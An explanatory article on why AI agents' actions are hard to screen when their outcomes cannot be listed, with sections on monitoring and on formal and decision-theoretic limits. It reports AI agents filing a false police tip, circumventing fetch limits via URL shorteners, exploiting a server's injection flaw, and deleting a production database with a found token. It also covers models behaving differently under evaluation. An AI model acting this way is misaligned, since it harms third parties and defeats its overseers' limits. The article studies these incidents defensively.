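# Screening the actions of AI agents when their outcomes cannot be listed in advance

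## What screening an agent's actions means

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools that change the state of other systems. These tools tend to be general, such as a web browser, a payment system or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Screening an agent's actions means deciding which may go ahead, which need changing and which a person should review first. This is easier for an ordinary program, because its developers decide in advance what it does and when. An agent with a browser can do most of what a person can do with one, on pages its developers have never seen, so they cannot list every possible outcome in advance.

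A system can be an agent whether or not a person supervises it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes agents as systems that take multi-step actions without human supervision, and many do work that way. But a system that must ask a person before every payment is still an agent, and the requirement to ask is a screen on its actions.

The incident behind that headline took place on 18 July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic. The company says its language model Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where members of the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings, and filled in the tip form. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and reported a sighting of someone matching the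 description, near the street named on the page. The site contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. The tip went to spam and never reached the police unit that vets such reports. Anthropic did not find it until 28 September.

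Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions. "But the instructions did not rule out form submissions", Anthropic acknowledged in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content for the task, not trying to mislead anyone. If that is right, screening for bad intentions would have found none.

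### Actions, outcomes and harms

Rules for an agent can list the actions it may take, the outcomes those actions may have, or the harms that people want to avoid. These lists are easy to confuse, and one sentence in the rules for the Philadelphia test switched from one to another.

An *action* is one tool call by the agent, such as a command, a form submission or a payment. Developers choose the tools, so they can list nearly all the kinds of action. A browser, for example, lets an agent open an address, click, type, scroll, upload a file and do a few other things. But the kind of action reveals little about what the agent is doing. Submitting a form is the same operation whether the agent is searching a library catalogue, joining a mailing list or reporting a sighting to homicide detectives. These cases differ in the destination and the text, which are known only once the agent is running.

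An *outcome* is everything that becomes different in the world because the agent took an action. This includes later and indirect effects, so a list of outcomes has no natural end. The Philadelphia submission put one false entry into a website's tip records, and later led to a meeting between the company and the police and to a public rebuke. If the tip had not gone to the spam folder, an officer might have spent a day on it, or gone to the named street and questioned whoever lived there. What happened depended on a spam filter, police staffing and the state of an investigation, and the model could not have learned about any of these from the page.

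Harms are the outcomes that people mind. The list of harms is short, and people can write it without knowing anything about browsers. It includes deceiving the police, wasting their time, and causing grief to victims' families. The Philadelphia police named one such harm in their statement when they called on technology companies to keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. A program can read from a tool call whether an agent pressed "submit", but not whether pressing it would deceive a detective. That requires tracing how the action could lead to the harm through its outcomes, which nobody can list in full.

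Four of the five prohibitions in the test were on specific actions: logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases. The fifth, against submitting anything destructive, named a harm, and the model had to work out which submissions would cause it. None of the five described an outcome. A false tip doesn't delete or break anything, so it is allowed under a narrow reading of "destructive", and it also complies with the rule on personal data. The model left the name and contact fields blank, as one would expect if it was following that rule, though this explanation is a guess.

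Adding form submissions to the forbidden actions would have stopped this tip, but it would also have blocked most site searches, many price filters and much of what "example tasks" on web pages involve. A browser could still have reached strangers in other ways, such as through a chat window or a link that confirms a booking as soon as someone opens it.

A longer list also helps only if the agent follows it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". The wording suggests that the model was supposed to stop there. If so, the model broke an existing rule, and better drafting would not fix that. Better drafting would help with the Philadelphia case, because no rule covered what the model did there.

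A list of actions can also fail when the agent reaches the forbidden result by a permitted route. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a category of cases in which Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. The software enforced these limits, so they did not depend on the model's obedience, but they still failed. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in the report "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping.

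### Describing what an action does

A *side effect* is a change the agent causes that it was not asked to make. The false entry in the tip records is an example. The model was asked to perform some example task on the page, so the submission was arguably part of the job, but nobody asked for an invented sighting in a police file. The same click did the work and caused the side effect, so a screen cannot always prevent side effects by removing actions that look irrelevant to the task.

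Saying what an agent changed requires a *baseline*, the state or action (often doing nothing) against which people compare an action's effects. If the baseline for the Philadelphia run is a model that reads the page and leaves, the difference is one false record. A before-and-after comparison gives a worse answer because it would also count any genuine tips that arrived in the weeks after 18 July, even though the model did not cause them.

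An action's *blast radius* is the set of systems and people that it can affect. The tip could have affected the website's records, the officers who vet reports, the people on the named street and the victim's family. This set was much larger than the group it did affect. Anthropic writes that the cases it found "had minimal real-world impact", but the company could only determine that afterwards. When the tip was submitted, nobody knew that it would go to spam. A screen that acts before the outcome is known has to assess an action by its blast radius.

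A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of an agent's actions and observations in one run. Some harm is visible only at this level. Bot Mutiny recounts another case from the same report, in which the model Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. On the university's server, it found a script that would return any file on request. It used the script to copy the script's own code, found an injection flaw in that code (a weakness that lets an outsider's input run as commands), and used the flaw to run commands on the server. The full sequence is a break-in, although the early steps, such as requesting a file from a public web server, look like a researcher's ordinary troubleshooting.

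Two numbers describe how well a screen works. The *false-negative rate* is the share of harmful actions that the screen lets through, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A screen that lets 2 of those 10 through has a false-negative rate of 20%. If it also blocks 99 of the 990 harmless actions, its false-positive rate is 10%. A person who reviews the 107 blocked actions will find only 8 harmful ones, or about twelve false alarms for every real problem, and may well begin to approve actions without reading them. The ratio of false alarms to real problems rises as harmful actions become rarer, even if both rates stay the same.

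Both rates depend on the actions in the sample. After the incidents, Anthropic built tooling that blocked every case in its report when tested, a false-negative rate of zero on that set. But the company already knew those cases, so the result is little evidence of whether the tooling would block the next unforeseen one, and it does not measure how the tooling treats harmless actions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts the company reviewed, and the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. Without these figures, an outsider cannot tell how often the earlier safeguards failed.

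### Where a screen can stand

A *screen* is any procedure that decides whether an action may go ahead, needs changing or should go to a person. Screening can take place before deployment, before an action, during a run or after it, and the sections below cover methods in roughly that order. Later screens can use more information about what the agent is doing, but they can prevent less.

Before deployment, people can study what might go wrong, test the agent and decide which tools it gets. This is the only stage at which they can rule out harms that nobody has thought of, because an agent cannot misuse a tool it doesn't have. If the test in July had used stored copies of web pages, no tip could have reached the police, whatever the instructions said. Anthropic has since moved some evaluations offline and cut live internet access for all internal ones until it confirms that its monitoring reliably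 catches such behaviour. This makes it harder to grade Claude on real-world tasks, which is why the company had enabled access in some tests.

Testing prevents less than removing a tool does. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluations help determine whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it. It reduces a safety evaluation to one question: "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Someone has to supply that input, and probably no one would have thought of a homicide tip form before July.

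An agent may also behave differently in a test than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which agents come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. They compared success rates in safety evaluations and in real use (production) on decisions that tested a comparable distinction. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective shifted success rates substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction if it was incorrect. So the scores partly reflected what the models guessed the test was for. These tests understated how well the models behaved in use, which is the safer error, but other tests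 could overstate it and let a dangerous agent through.

A screen placed directly before an action can check the actual call, including its destination and contents, which no planner could have seen. In Philadelphia, the site's address, the form's purpose and the text of the tip were all available just before the model submitted it. The tip claimed a sighting that a language model cannot have had. A checker with those facts would have had good grounds to stop the submission, and stopping it then would have prevented the whole outcome. But the checker has to predict the outcome of every action without making the agent uselessly slow.

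A monitor can read the trajectory during a run and halt the agent, but it can prevent only what has not yet happened. Monitoring therefore suits harms that build up over several steps. In the university case, a monitor that raised the alarm when the model copied the script's code would have been too late to prevent the copying, but could still have stopped the commands. It would have been little use against the police tip, because the harm came from a single submission, and the tip was already on the police website by the time that submission appeared in the trajectory.

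A review after the run can't prevent the actions it examines. It counts as a screen because its findings are used to make decisions about later actions, and reviewers can sometimes limit the damage, for instance by warning the people affected. According to Rijo, most of the cases in Anthropic's report came from a review of transcripts that began in July 2026. The reviewers first looked for severe incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, where internet access was meant to be off. They later widened the search to runs that were deliberately given internet access, and then to less serious behaviour. The run that produced the tip had such access, so it was outside the review's original scope. The Straits Times reports that after finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the automated test and added a validation step for future ones.

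According to ABC News, the tip did not reach the detectives in July because it went to spam at the receiving end, and officials did not explain why. None of the company's own safeguards blocked it. A developer cannot control whether the next recipient has a filter or what that filter catches.

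## Why the outcomes cannot all be listed

Before July 2026, a developer could have listed a false tip to the police as a possible outcome. Nobody did, but that alone does not prove that a complete list is impossible. People who say it is impossible may mean that there are too many outcomes to write down, that no procedure can decide which will occur, or that some cannot be described in the terms now available. These claims rest on different arguments, some much stronger than others.

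### Too many sequences to write down

Suppose an agent has 20 tools and calls one of them at each step. Over 50 steps, there are 20⁵⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁵. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need more than 10⁴⁸ years to check them all. The length of the run matters most. The same computer would check all the 10-step sequences in under three hours, but the 15-step sequences would take about a thousand years.

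The true number is far higher, because this count treats all calls to the same tool as identical. If each tool accepted just ten different arguments, such as addresses or sums of money, there would be about 10¹¹⁵ sequences. The same sequence can also end differently depending on the state of the systems it touches. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that an agent's tool access, instructions and memory can differ from one run to the next. Adding five tools to the original 20 multiplies the number of 50-step sequences by about 70,000.

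Lou and colleagues contrast such agents with older planning programs, which worked with predefined states and actions that a person could list. The older programs also faced a huge number of possible sequences of actions, but because their states were fixed, a designer could write rules that covered every sequence without examining each one. A short description can cover a very large number of cases. Chess, for example, has far more than 10⁶⁵ possible games, but its rules fill only a few pages.

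Grouping the cases can shorten the description. Suppose a developer sorts the 20 tools into four kinds: those that read, change stored data, send something out, or make payments. A screen that checks only which kinds occur in a run has to handle 15 possible results instead of 10⁶⁵ sequences.

But this grouping discards the order of the actions. An agent that reads a customer's file and then emails a stranger gets the same answer as one that emails the stranger first, although an email cannot leak a file that the agent has not yet read. It also discards what the email says and whether the agent made one payment or forty. A developer can restore some of the order by recording, for each of the 16 ordered pairs of kinds, whether an action of one kind came before an action of the other. This gives at most 65,536 answers, which a computer can easily go through. But the developer has to suspect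 that order matters before recording it, and an unforeseen harm may depend on a distinction that the developer did not think to record.

Published taxonomies of AI risk group harms instead of actions. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) explain that these taxonomies often sort risks by domain, cause and consequence. One has four top-level domains: societal risks, content safety, legal and rights risks, and system and operational risks. A false tip to the police would fit under at least one of these, but a true tip raises legal questions too, so the domain does not help a screen tell them apart. François and colleagues call for expanded taxonomies and warn that new uses keep appearing, which makes it hard to keep safety tools up to date. Their example is medical transcription software, which has put imagined treatments into patients' records.

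The counting argument therefore rules out a list of every sequence, but not a list of categories. The difficulty is choosing categories narrow enough to decide a particular case.

### Deriving outcomes from rules

Instead of listing outcomes, a developer could write general rules about what actions do and let a program derive the outcome of each case. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a difficulty with this approach in 1969, when they tried to prove in formal logic that one person could get into conversation with another by telephone. They had to add the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because their other rules didn't imply it. The need to state which facts each action leaves unchanged is called the *frame problem*. With *n* actions and *m* facts that could change, a developer may need up to *n* × *m* of these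 statements, one for each pair of action and fact. For 20 tools and 1,000 facts, that is 20,000 statements.

In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to shorten the list by writing a single rule for each fact: the fact is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was already true and the action does not make it false. This replaces the 20,000 statements with 1,000 rules, and the author of the rules no longer has to write down what stays the same. But each rule is correct only if the author has listed every way an action can make the fact true or false.

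Indirect effects are especially easy to miss. Logicians call the difficulty of representing them the *ramification problem*. A standard example is a suitcase that springs open when both of its latches are up. Lifting the left latch opens the suitcase only if the right one is already up, so lifting a latch does not always have the same effect. Later work adds causal rules, such as "if both latches are up, the suitcase opens", and uses a program to work out the indirect effects from them.

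The same approach works for software if someone has written down every link. Suppose an agent deletes a file that a nightly job reads, and the company's invoices depend on that job. A program with a rule for each link can predict that deleting the file will stop the invoices. If the rule about the nightly job is missing, the program will give no warning of the gap. It will predict that the invoices are safe, because it treats anything that no rule changes as staying the same.

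### What no procedure can decide

Even with complete information about the rules, some questions about programs cannot be answered by any general method. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which starts from Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop (the halting problem). Suppose some program *q* has a property that a program which never produces anything lacks. For any program *M* and input *w*, we can write a new program that first runs *M* on *w* without showing the result, and then behaves exactly like *q*. The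 new program has the property if *M* stops. Otherwise it never produces anything, so it lacks the property. A procedure that could always detect the property could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends Rice's theorem to interactive agents by treating the whole history of an agent's interaction with its environment as the output of one program. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies the same kind of reasoning to a screen that reads the programs an AI assistant writes and decides which may run. The screen must back every verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check. If it enforces a ban on an operation, it can confirm any violation by running the program until the violation happens, but no set of checkable rules can clear every safe program. If it enforces a requirement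 that the output not depend on a secret, no set of checkable rules can confirm every compliant program, and none can confirm every violation.

One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is short and easy to read, and it passes every test of limited length. But it is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture, which was still open in November 2026.

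These results apply only to programs with no fixed limit on time and memory. A real computer has finite memory. With *m* bits it can be in at most 2ᵐ states, so a deterministic program that runs for that many steps without performing the forbidden operation must have repeated a state, and it will keep repeating the same steps without ever performing the operation. The question is therefore decidable for such a machine, and the obstacle is the number of states rather than Rice's theorem. A single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

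A time limit also makes the question decidable, since a screen can run the program in isolation until the time is up. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can finish much sooner in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, which makes any early verdict wrong. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time was always right, and the other seven were always wrong.

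Such programs are contrived, and ordinary ones are much easier to screen. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length. This suggests that the limits matter most when someone is trying to defeat the screen. The result is weak evidence about real agents, whose code is very different from random instructions, and Pérez-Acle does not offer it as an estimate for them.

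The proofs also assume that the screen can read the whole program and that the forbidden operation is a specific event. A screen usually has less information, and someone has to recognise the harm. In Philadelphia, what happened to the tip depended on a spam filter that the developer knew nothing about, and unlimited computing time would not have supplied that information.

### Possibilities that nobody has in mind

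Decision theory usually describes a choice as a table, with a row for each option and a column for each way the world might be. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give the example of a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to control prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The table has one column for the moth eating the cactus and one for it not eating the cactus, but none for the possibility that the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself. Australia released such a moth in the 1920s and it eradicated the cactus, but some other introductions of this kind ended badly.

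The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory underlies this approach, recognised that people decide with simplified tables, which he called *small worlds*. The probabilities in a small world still add up to one, so a missing possibility has no probability at all, rather than a low one. Decision theorists call this *unawareness*. For Steele and Stefánsson, a person is aware of a possibility if that person could take it into account in the decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, people can be unaware of something because nobody has the concept yet, as with early industrialists and the greenhouse effect, or because it slipped their mind.

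Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that the standard kind of table, however large, cannot represent the decision-maker's own unawareness. Their example is a man who is having a house built and does not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wants it. (It comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who made this mistake with his own house.) The man does not know that the regulations forbid the driveway, and he does not know that he doesn't know, because the question has never occurred to him.

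In their model, an *event* is a set of possible states of the world, such as all the states in which the regulations forbid the driveway. They assume the following about unawareness of an event E:

- *Plausibility:* someone who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they don't know it.
- *KU introspection:* nobody knows that they are unaware of E in particular, although they may know that they have missed something.
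- *AU introspection:* someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Standard models usually add *necessitation*, which means that people know whatever is true in every state. Suppose the man is unaware of E. By AU introspection, he is unaware of his own unawareness of E. By plausibility, he then does not know that he doesn't know about this unawareness. But by KU introspection, he doesn't know about it in any state, so by necessitation he knows that he doesn't know about it. This is a contradiction, so nobody in the model can be unaware of anything.

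Dekel and colleagues tried replacing necessitation with two weaker assumptions, but neither helps much. The first is *monotonicity*, which means that someone who knows E also knows whatever E implies. Under this assumption, a person who is unaware of one event knows nothing. The second is *weak necessitation*, which means that people know the obvious tautologies about anything they are aware of. Under this one, a person who is unaware of one event is unaware of every event and again knows nothing.

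Researchers disagree about which assumption to drop. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) argues that real unawareness violates necessitation, so necessitation cannot be used to refute the standard model. Rathke also proposes a revised version of the model that allows unawareness. Dekel and colleagues prefer to drop the assumption that every state describes the world completely. In the states that the man considers possible, a statement about the regulations would then be neither true nor false. They construct a small example in which this removes the contradiction.

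The theorem shows that a standard table cannot represent a person whose list of outcomes is incomplete. It does not show that some outcomes are impossible to describe. With the repair that Dekel and colleagues suggest, a developer could draw up a full table of the world and a less complete one for the agent. But this doesn't help with outcomes the developer is unaware of, because the developer has no fuller table to compare their own with.

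### When someone discovers a new outcome

In ordinary Bayesian learning, new information rules out possibilities, and the remaining ones share the probability. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, consider how probabilities should change when the set of possibilities grows, as it does when someone discovers an outcome that was missing from the table. They define a state by what each available action would lead to, so two actions with two possible consequences each give four states. Discovering a third possible consequence for both actions raises the number to nine.

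Suppose an agent can update a server by patching it or by reinstalling the software. Its developer believes each method will either work or leave the old version running, and then learns that the server may fail to start at all. The table below shows two ways the developer could update these beliefs.

| What the two methods would do | Before the discovery | After, with 20% for the new states | After, with 50% for the new states |
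|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both work | 40% | 32% | 20% |
| Only patching works | 30% | 24% | 15% |
| Only reinstalling works | 20% | 16% | 10% |
| Neither works, and the old version keeps running | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| At least one stops the server from starting | not in the table | 20% | 50% |

In both cases the old states keep their ratio of 4:3:2:1. Karni and Vierø derive this from the assumption that a discovery does not change a person's preferences between options that differ only in the old states. Their theory does not determine how much probability the new states should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine the initial probabilities either. This is a fair defence of the theory, but the developer still has to get the probability of the new states from another source.

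The fixed ratios are also open to dispute. Suppose a nearly full disk keeps the server from starting and also makes patching less likely to work. The discovery gives the developer a reason to trust patching less, so the old ratios should change. A defender of fixed ratios could say that the developer has learned both a new possibility and some evidence about the disk, and that the usual rules can handle the evidence separately. In practice, the two may be hard to separate. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the theory so that a discovery can rule out some of the old states. Steele and Stefánsson accept that becoming aware of new possibilities can change beliefs radically and unpredictably.

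Some surprises don't involve any new outcome. Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who put the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about standing water and yellow fever, but not about the link between them. In Karni and Vierø's theory, the state in which the bowls spread the disease was already listed, with a probability of zero.

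The Philadelphia tip was more like a new combination of known things than the discovery of an unknown disease. Web forms, language models and police tip lines all had names, but no one had connected them. Some outcomes may well be impossible to describe in existing terms, but that explains few of the surprises that agents have caused so far.

### Kauffman's argument about uses

The biologist Stuart Kauffman makes the stronger claim that nobody can state all the uses of a thing in advance, even in principle. A screwdriver, one of his examples, can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Each use depends on what else is around and what someone wants to do. The uses also have no natural order, so there is no way to step from one to the next until they run out. Kauffman concludes that no algorithm could list them all. He makes a similar argument about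 organs that take on new functions through evolution, such as the swim bladder, which he takes to have evolved from the lungs of early fish.

Agents also find unexpected uses for things. For example, Claude used URL shorteners, which people built to shorten long addresses, to get around a limit on fetching web pages.

Kauffman's conclusion goes further than the example supports. A program could print every 20-word sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. These 10⁸⁰ sequences would include a description of every use that can be described in 20 of those words. The program could not identify which sequences describe real uses, so the difficulty is in recognising the uses, not in generating a list that contains them. Kauffman could reply that some future uses will need words that do not exist yet. That is possible, although people can often explain a new word with older ones.

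Some uses of a tool are impossible, and someone can know this without a complete list of what the tool can do. A screwdriver has no power source, so it cannot boil a kettle, however inventive its owner is.

### Adding "something else" to the list

A developer could also complete the list by adding the entry "something else", which would cover every outcome not named. But to use this entry in a decision, a screen needs estimates of how likely it is and how good or bad it would be.

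Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, develop a theory that gives a catch-all outcome, "something else", both a probability and a value. In their example, someone chooses between an established drug and a new one that may have unforeseen side effects. The theory allows the catch-all to have a higher probability for the new drug. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the old drug has a 60% chance of success and no chance of an unforeseen effect. Its expected value is 0.6. The new drug has a 70% chance of success, a 20% chance of failure and a 10% chance of "something else". If the value of "something else" is *u*, the new drug's expected value is 0.7 + 0.1*u*. The new drug is the better choice if *u* is greater than −1 and the worse choice if *u* is less than −1, so the decision depends on the value of an outcome that nobody can describe.

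In the theory, this value represents the person's attitude to the unknown, such as fear or excitement. The person's choices can reveal this attitude, but facts about the drugs do not determine it. Two developers could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to allow an action, because one is more afraid of the unknown.

The probability that something unlisted will happen is easier to make sense of, because people can bet on it and settle the bet afterwards. Karni and Vierø argue that this is why adding the catch-all to a standard model is not enough. Such a model would include an option that is certain to produce "something else", and nobody can say what that option would be. The model's states are also fixed in advance, so it could not be used to assign a probability to the discovery of a new consequence or to track how that probability changes afterwards.

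A discovery may make further surprises seem more or less likely. Karni and Vierø observe that exploring the Earth left fewer regions to find, whereas discovering the structure of DNA opened up new questions. Their theory allows either reaction. A developer who learns of the Philadelphia tip could conclude that one fewer surprise remains, or that the test was less well understood than it seemed. With the right statistical methods, records of past surprises can help the developer decide which conclusion to draw.

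A catch-all entry such as "something else" can make a screen more cautious about unfamiliar actions if the screen gives those actions a higher probability of an unforeseen result. If the entry has the same probability and value for every action, it does not change how the actions rank. A catch-all also doesn't help anyone prevent the harm, because it lacks the detail that an entry like "an officer wastes a day on a false tip" gives about whom to warn and what to check.

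### Limits that hold without a complete list

None of these arguments rules out useful categories, or limits on what can happen. A screen does not have to classify every program correctly, as Pérez-Acle points out. It needs a checkable set of programs that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must forbid. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

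Pérez-Acle measured how often screening rejects safe programs, using very small model programs. One rule admitted a program only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. This rule never let an unsafe program through, but its false-positive rate was 28.1% for programs with three states and 52.7% for programs with five. Pérez-Acle also recommends requirements that an agent can meet by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A finite record can prove that the agent has done this, but it cannot prove that a program without a time limit will never take a given action.

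Observing an agent can also narrow down what it might choose in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent makes the best choice according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have observed it. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its developers want to use it on patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. The observations narrow the expected advantage of one treatment over the other, according to the AI's model, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes zero, so the AI could choose either treatment. In other cases, the range is narrow enough to exclude some decisions, and observing the agent in more settings can narrow it further.

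To do the calculation, the developers must say what will change, in this case the patients' blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if developers know only that something about certain variables will change, and nothing about how, they cannot use the agent's past behaviour to rule out any decision.

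## How unforeseen interactions produce harm

In Philadelphia, the tip form worked as intended and the model was doing its assigned task, but together they produced a false report. Engineers and sociologists had studied accidents of this kind for decades before language models could use browsers.

### Accidents in which the parts work

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that two properties make some systems prone to accidents that nobody foresees. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, leaving little time to intervene. By "normal", Perrow meant that such accidents follow from the system's design, not that they happen often.

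One of Perrow's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

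Perrow also warned that every added safety device is one more part that can interact with the rest. The same is true of a screen on an agent's actions. Critics reply that neither complexity nor tight coupling has an agreed measure, and that anyone who already knows about an accident can find complexity in the system that had it. Studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control also found complex, tightly coupled operations with very few accidents.

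The engineer Nancy Leveson describes accidents as failures to enforce a constraint on how parts behave together. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a standard example. The lander's legs probably sent a brief false signal when they unfolded, which the software processed as touchdown, shutting off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The engineers who built the legs knew about such signals, but they were not included in the software's requirements. Both parts met their specifications, but nothing enforced the constraint that the engines must run until the lander reaches the ground.

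In Leveson's account, a controller relies on a model of the process it controls, and it can issue harmful commands when that model is wrong. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies because their accidents are unavoidable. In Leveson's view, designers can still do more to prevent accidents, because they can state and enforce a constraint without predicting every way of breaking it. Leveson's method of hazard analysis starts from such constraints.

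### Two telephone features that conflict

Telephone engineers had a similar problem in the 1980s, as companies added services such as call waiting and call forwarding to their networks. Two services that worked separately could malfunction when used together. Engineers call this the *feature interaction problem*.

Suppose Anna blocks outgoing calls from her home to a chat line so that her son cannot ring it. Her friend Ben forwards all his incoming calls to the same chat line. When Anna's son dials Ben's number, the blocking feature lets the call through because the number is not on Anna's list. Ben's forwarding feature then sends the call on, so the boy reaches the chat line even though both features worked as specified.

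One repair is to check the line that finally rings instead of the number dialled, but Anna's telephone company would then need to know where Ben forwards his calls, which Ben may want to keep private. The right repair also depends on why Anna blocked the number. If she only wanted to avoid the charges, there may be no problem, because the person who forwards a call often pays for the forwarded part. The specification was "block calls to this number", and nobody had to decide whether that included forwarded calls until someone combined the two features.

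URL shorteners can defeat a limit on which web pages an agent may fetch. If the limit checks only the address in the request, the agent can still reach a blocked page through a short address that redirects to it.

A telephone network with 100 features has 4,950 pairs to test and 161,700 groups of three. The telephone company at least has a list of its own features. An agent on the web also interacts with features that other organisations built, and these can change without notice.

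Timing can cause trouble even between copies of the same program. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Amazon's explanation of an outage in its cloud service in October 2025. For resilience, Amazon ran several independent copies of a program that updates the internet addresses of its servers. One copy checked that its set of addresses was newer than the set in use, but it was running late, and another copy applied an even newer set before it finished. The late copy then replaced that set with its own older one. The other copy was clearing out old sets, and it deleted the one that was now in use. Screening has the same weakness if the situation changes after an agent's action is approved but before the agent carries it out.

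### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers relied on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

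The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both production data and the backups stored in the same volume.

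The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane's account dates from about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet say whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered all the customer's data, as its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab also says that Railway keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

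| Link in the chain | Who could have foreseen it | What would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose deletion as the remedy for a credential mismatch | Cursor and PocketOS, which both had rules against destructive actions | Stopping to report the mismatch |
| The agent found a working token in an unrelated file | PocketOS, which kept the token there | Keeping tokens where the agent cannot read them |
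| A token for managing domains could also delete volumes | Railway, which designed the permissions | A token that allows only changes to domains |
| The volume held production data | Anyone who looked up what the volume contained | Looking this up before deleting |
| Railway carried out the request immediately | Railway, whose dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion | The same delay for requests from programs |
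| The backups disappeared with the volume | Railway, and customers who had read its documentation closely | A backup that the customer can reach elsewhere (this would have shortened the outage, not prevented it) |

Each link was foreseeable, but no single organisation was in a good position to foresee the whole chain. Railway knew what the token could do, but not that it was in a file an agent could read. PocketOS could have known about the file, but Crane says nothing in Railway's process for creating tokens warned how much they could do. Cursor's developers knew that agents sometimes take destructive steps, but not what this customer's token gave access to.

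A delay on deletion is also more dependable than keeping a token away from the agent. An agent that cannot find one token may look for another, as in the cases of "persistence" that Anthropic reported. The delay applies to the volume itself, so it works however the agent got access. Railway has since added the delay. The mistake took nine seconds to make, and people would now have two days to notice it, which loosens the coupling in Perrow's terms.

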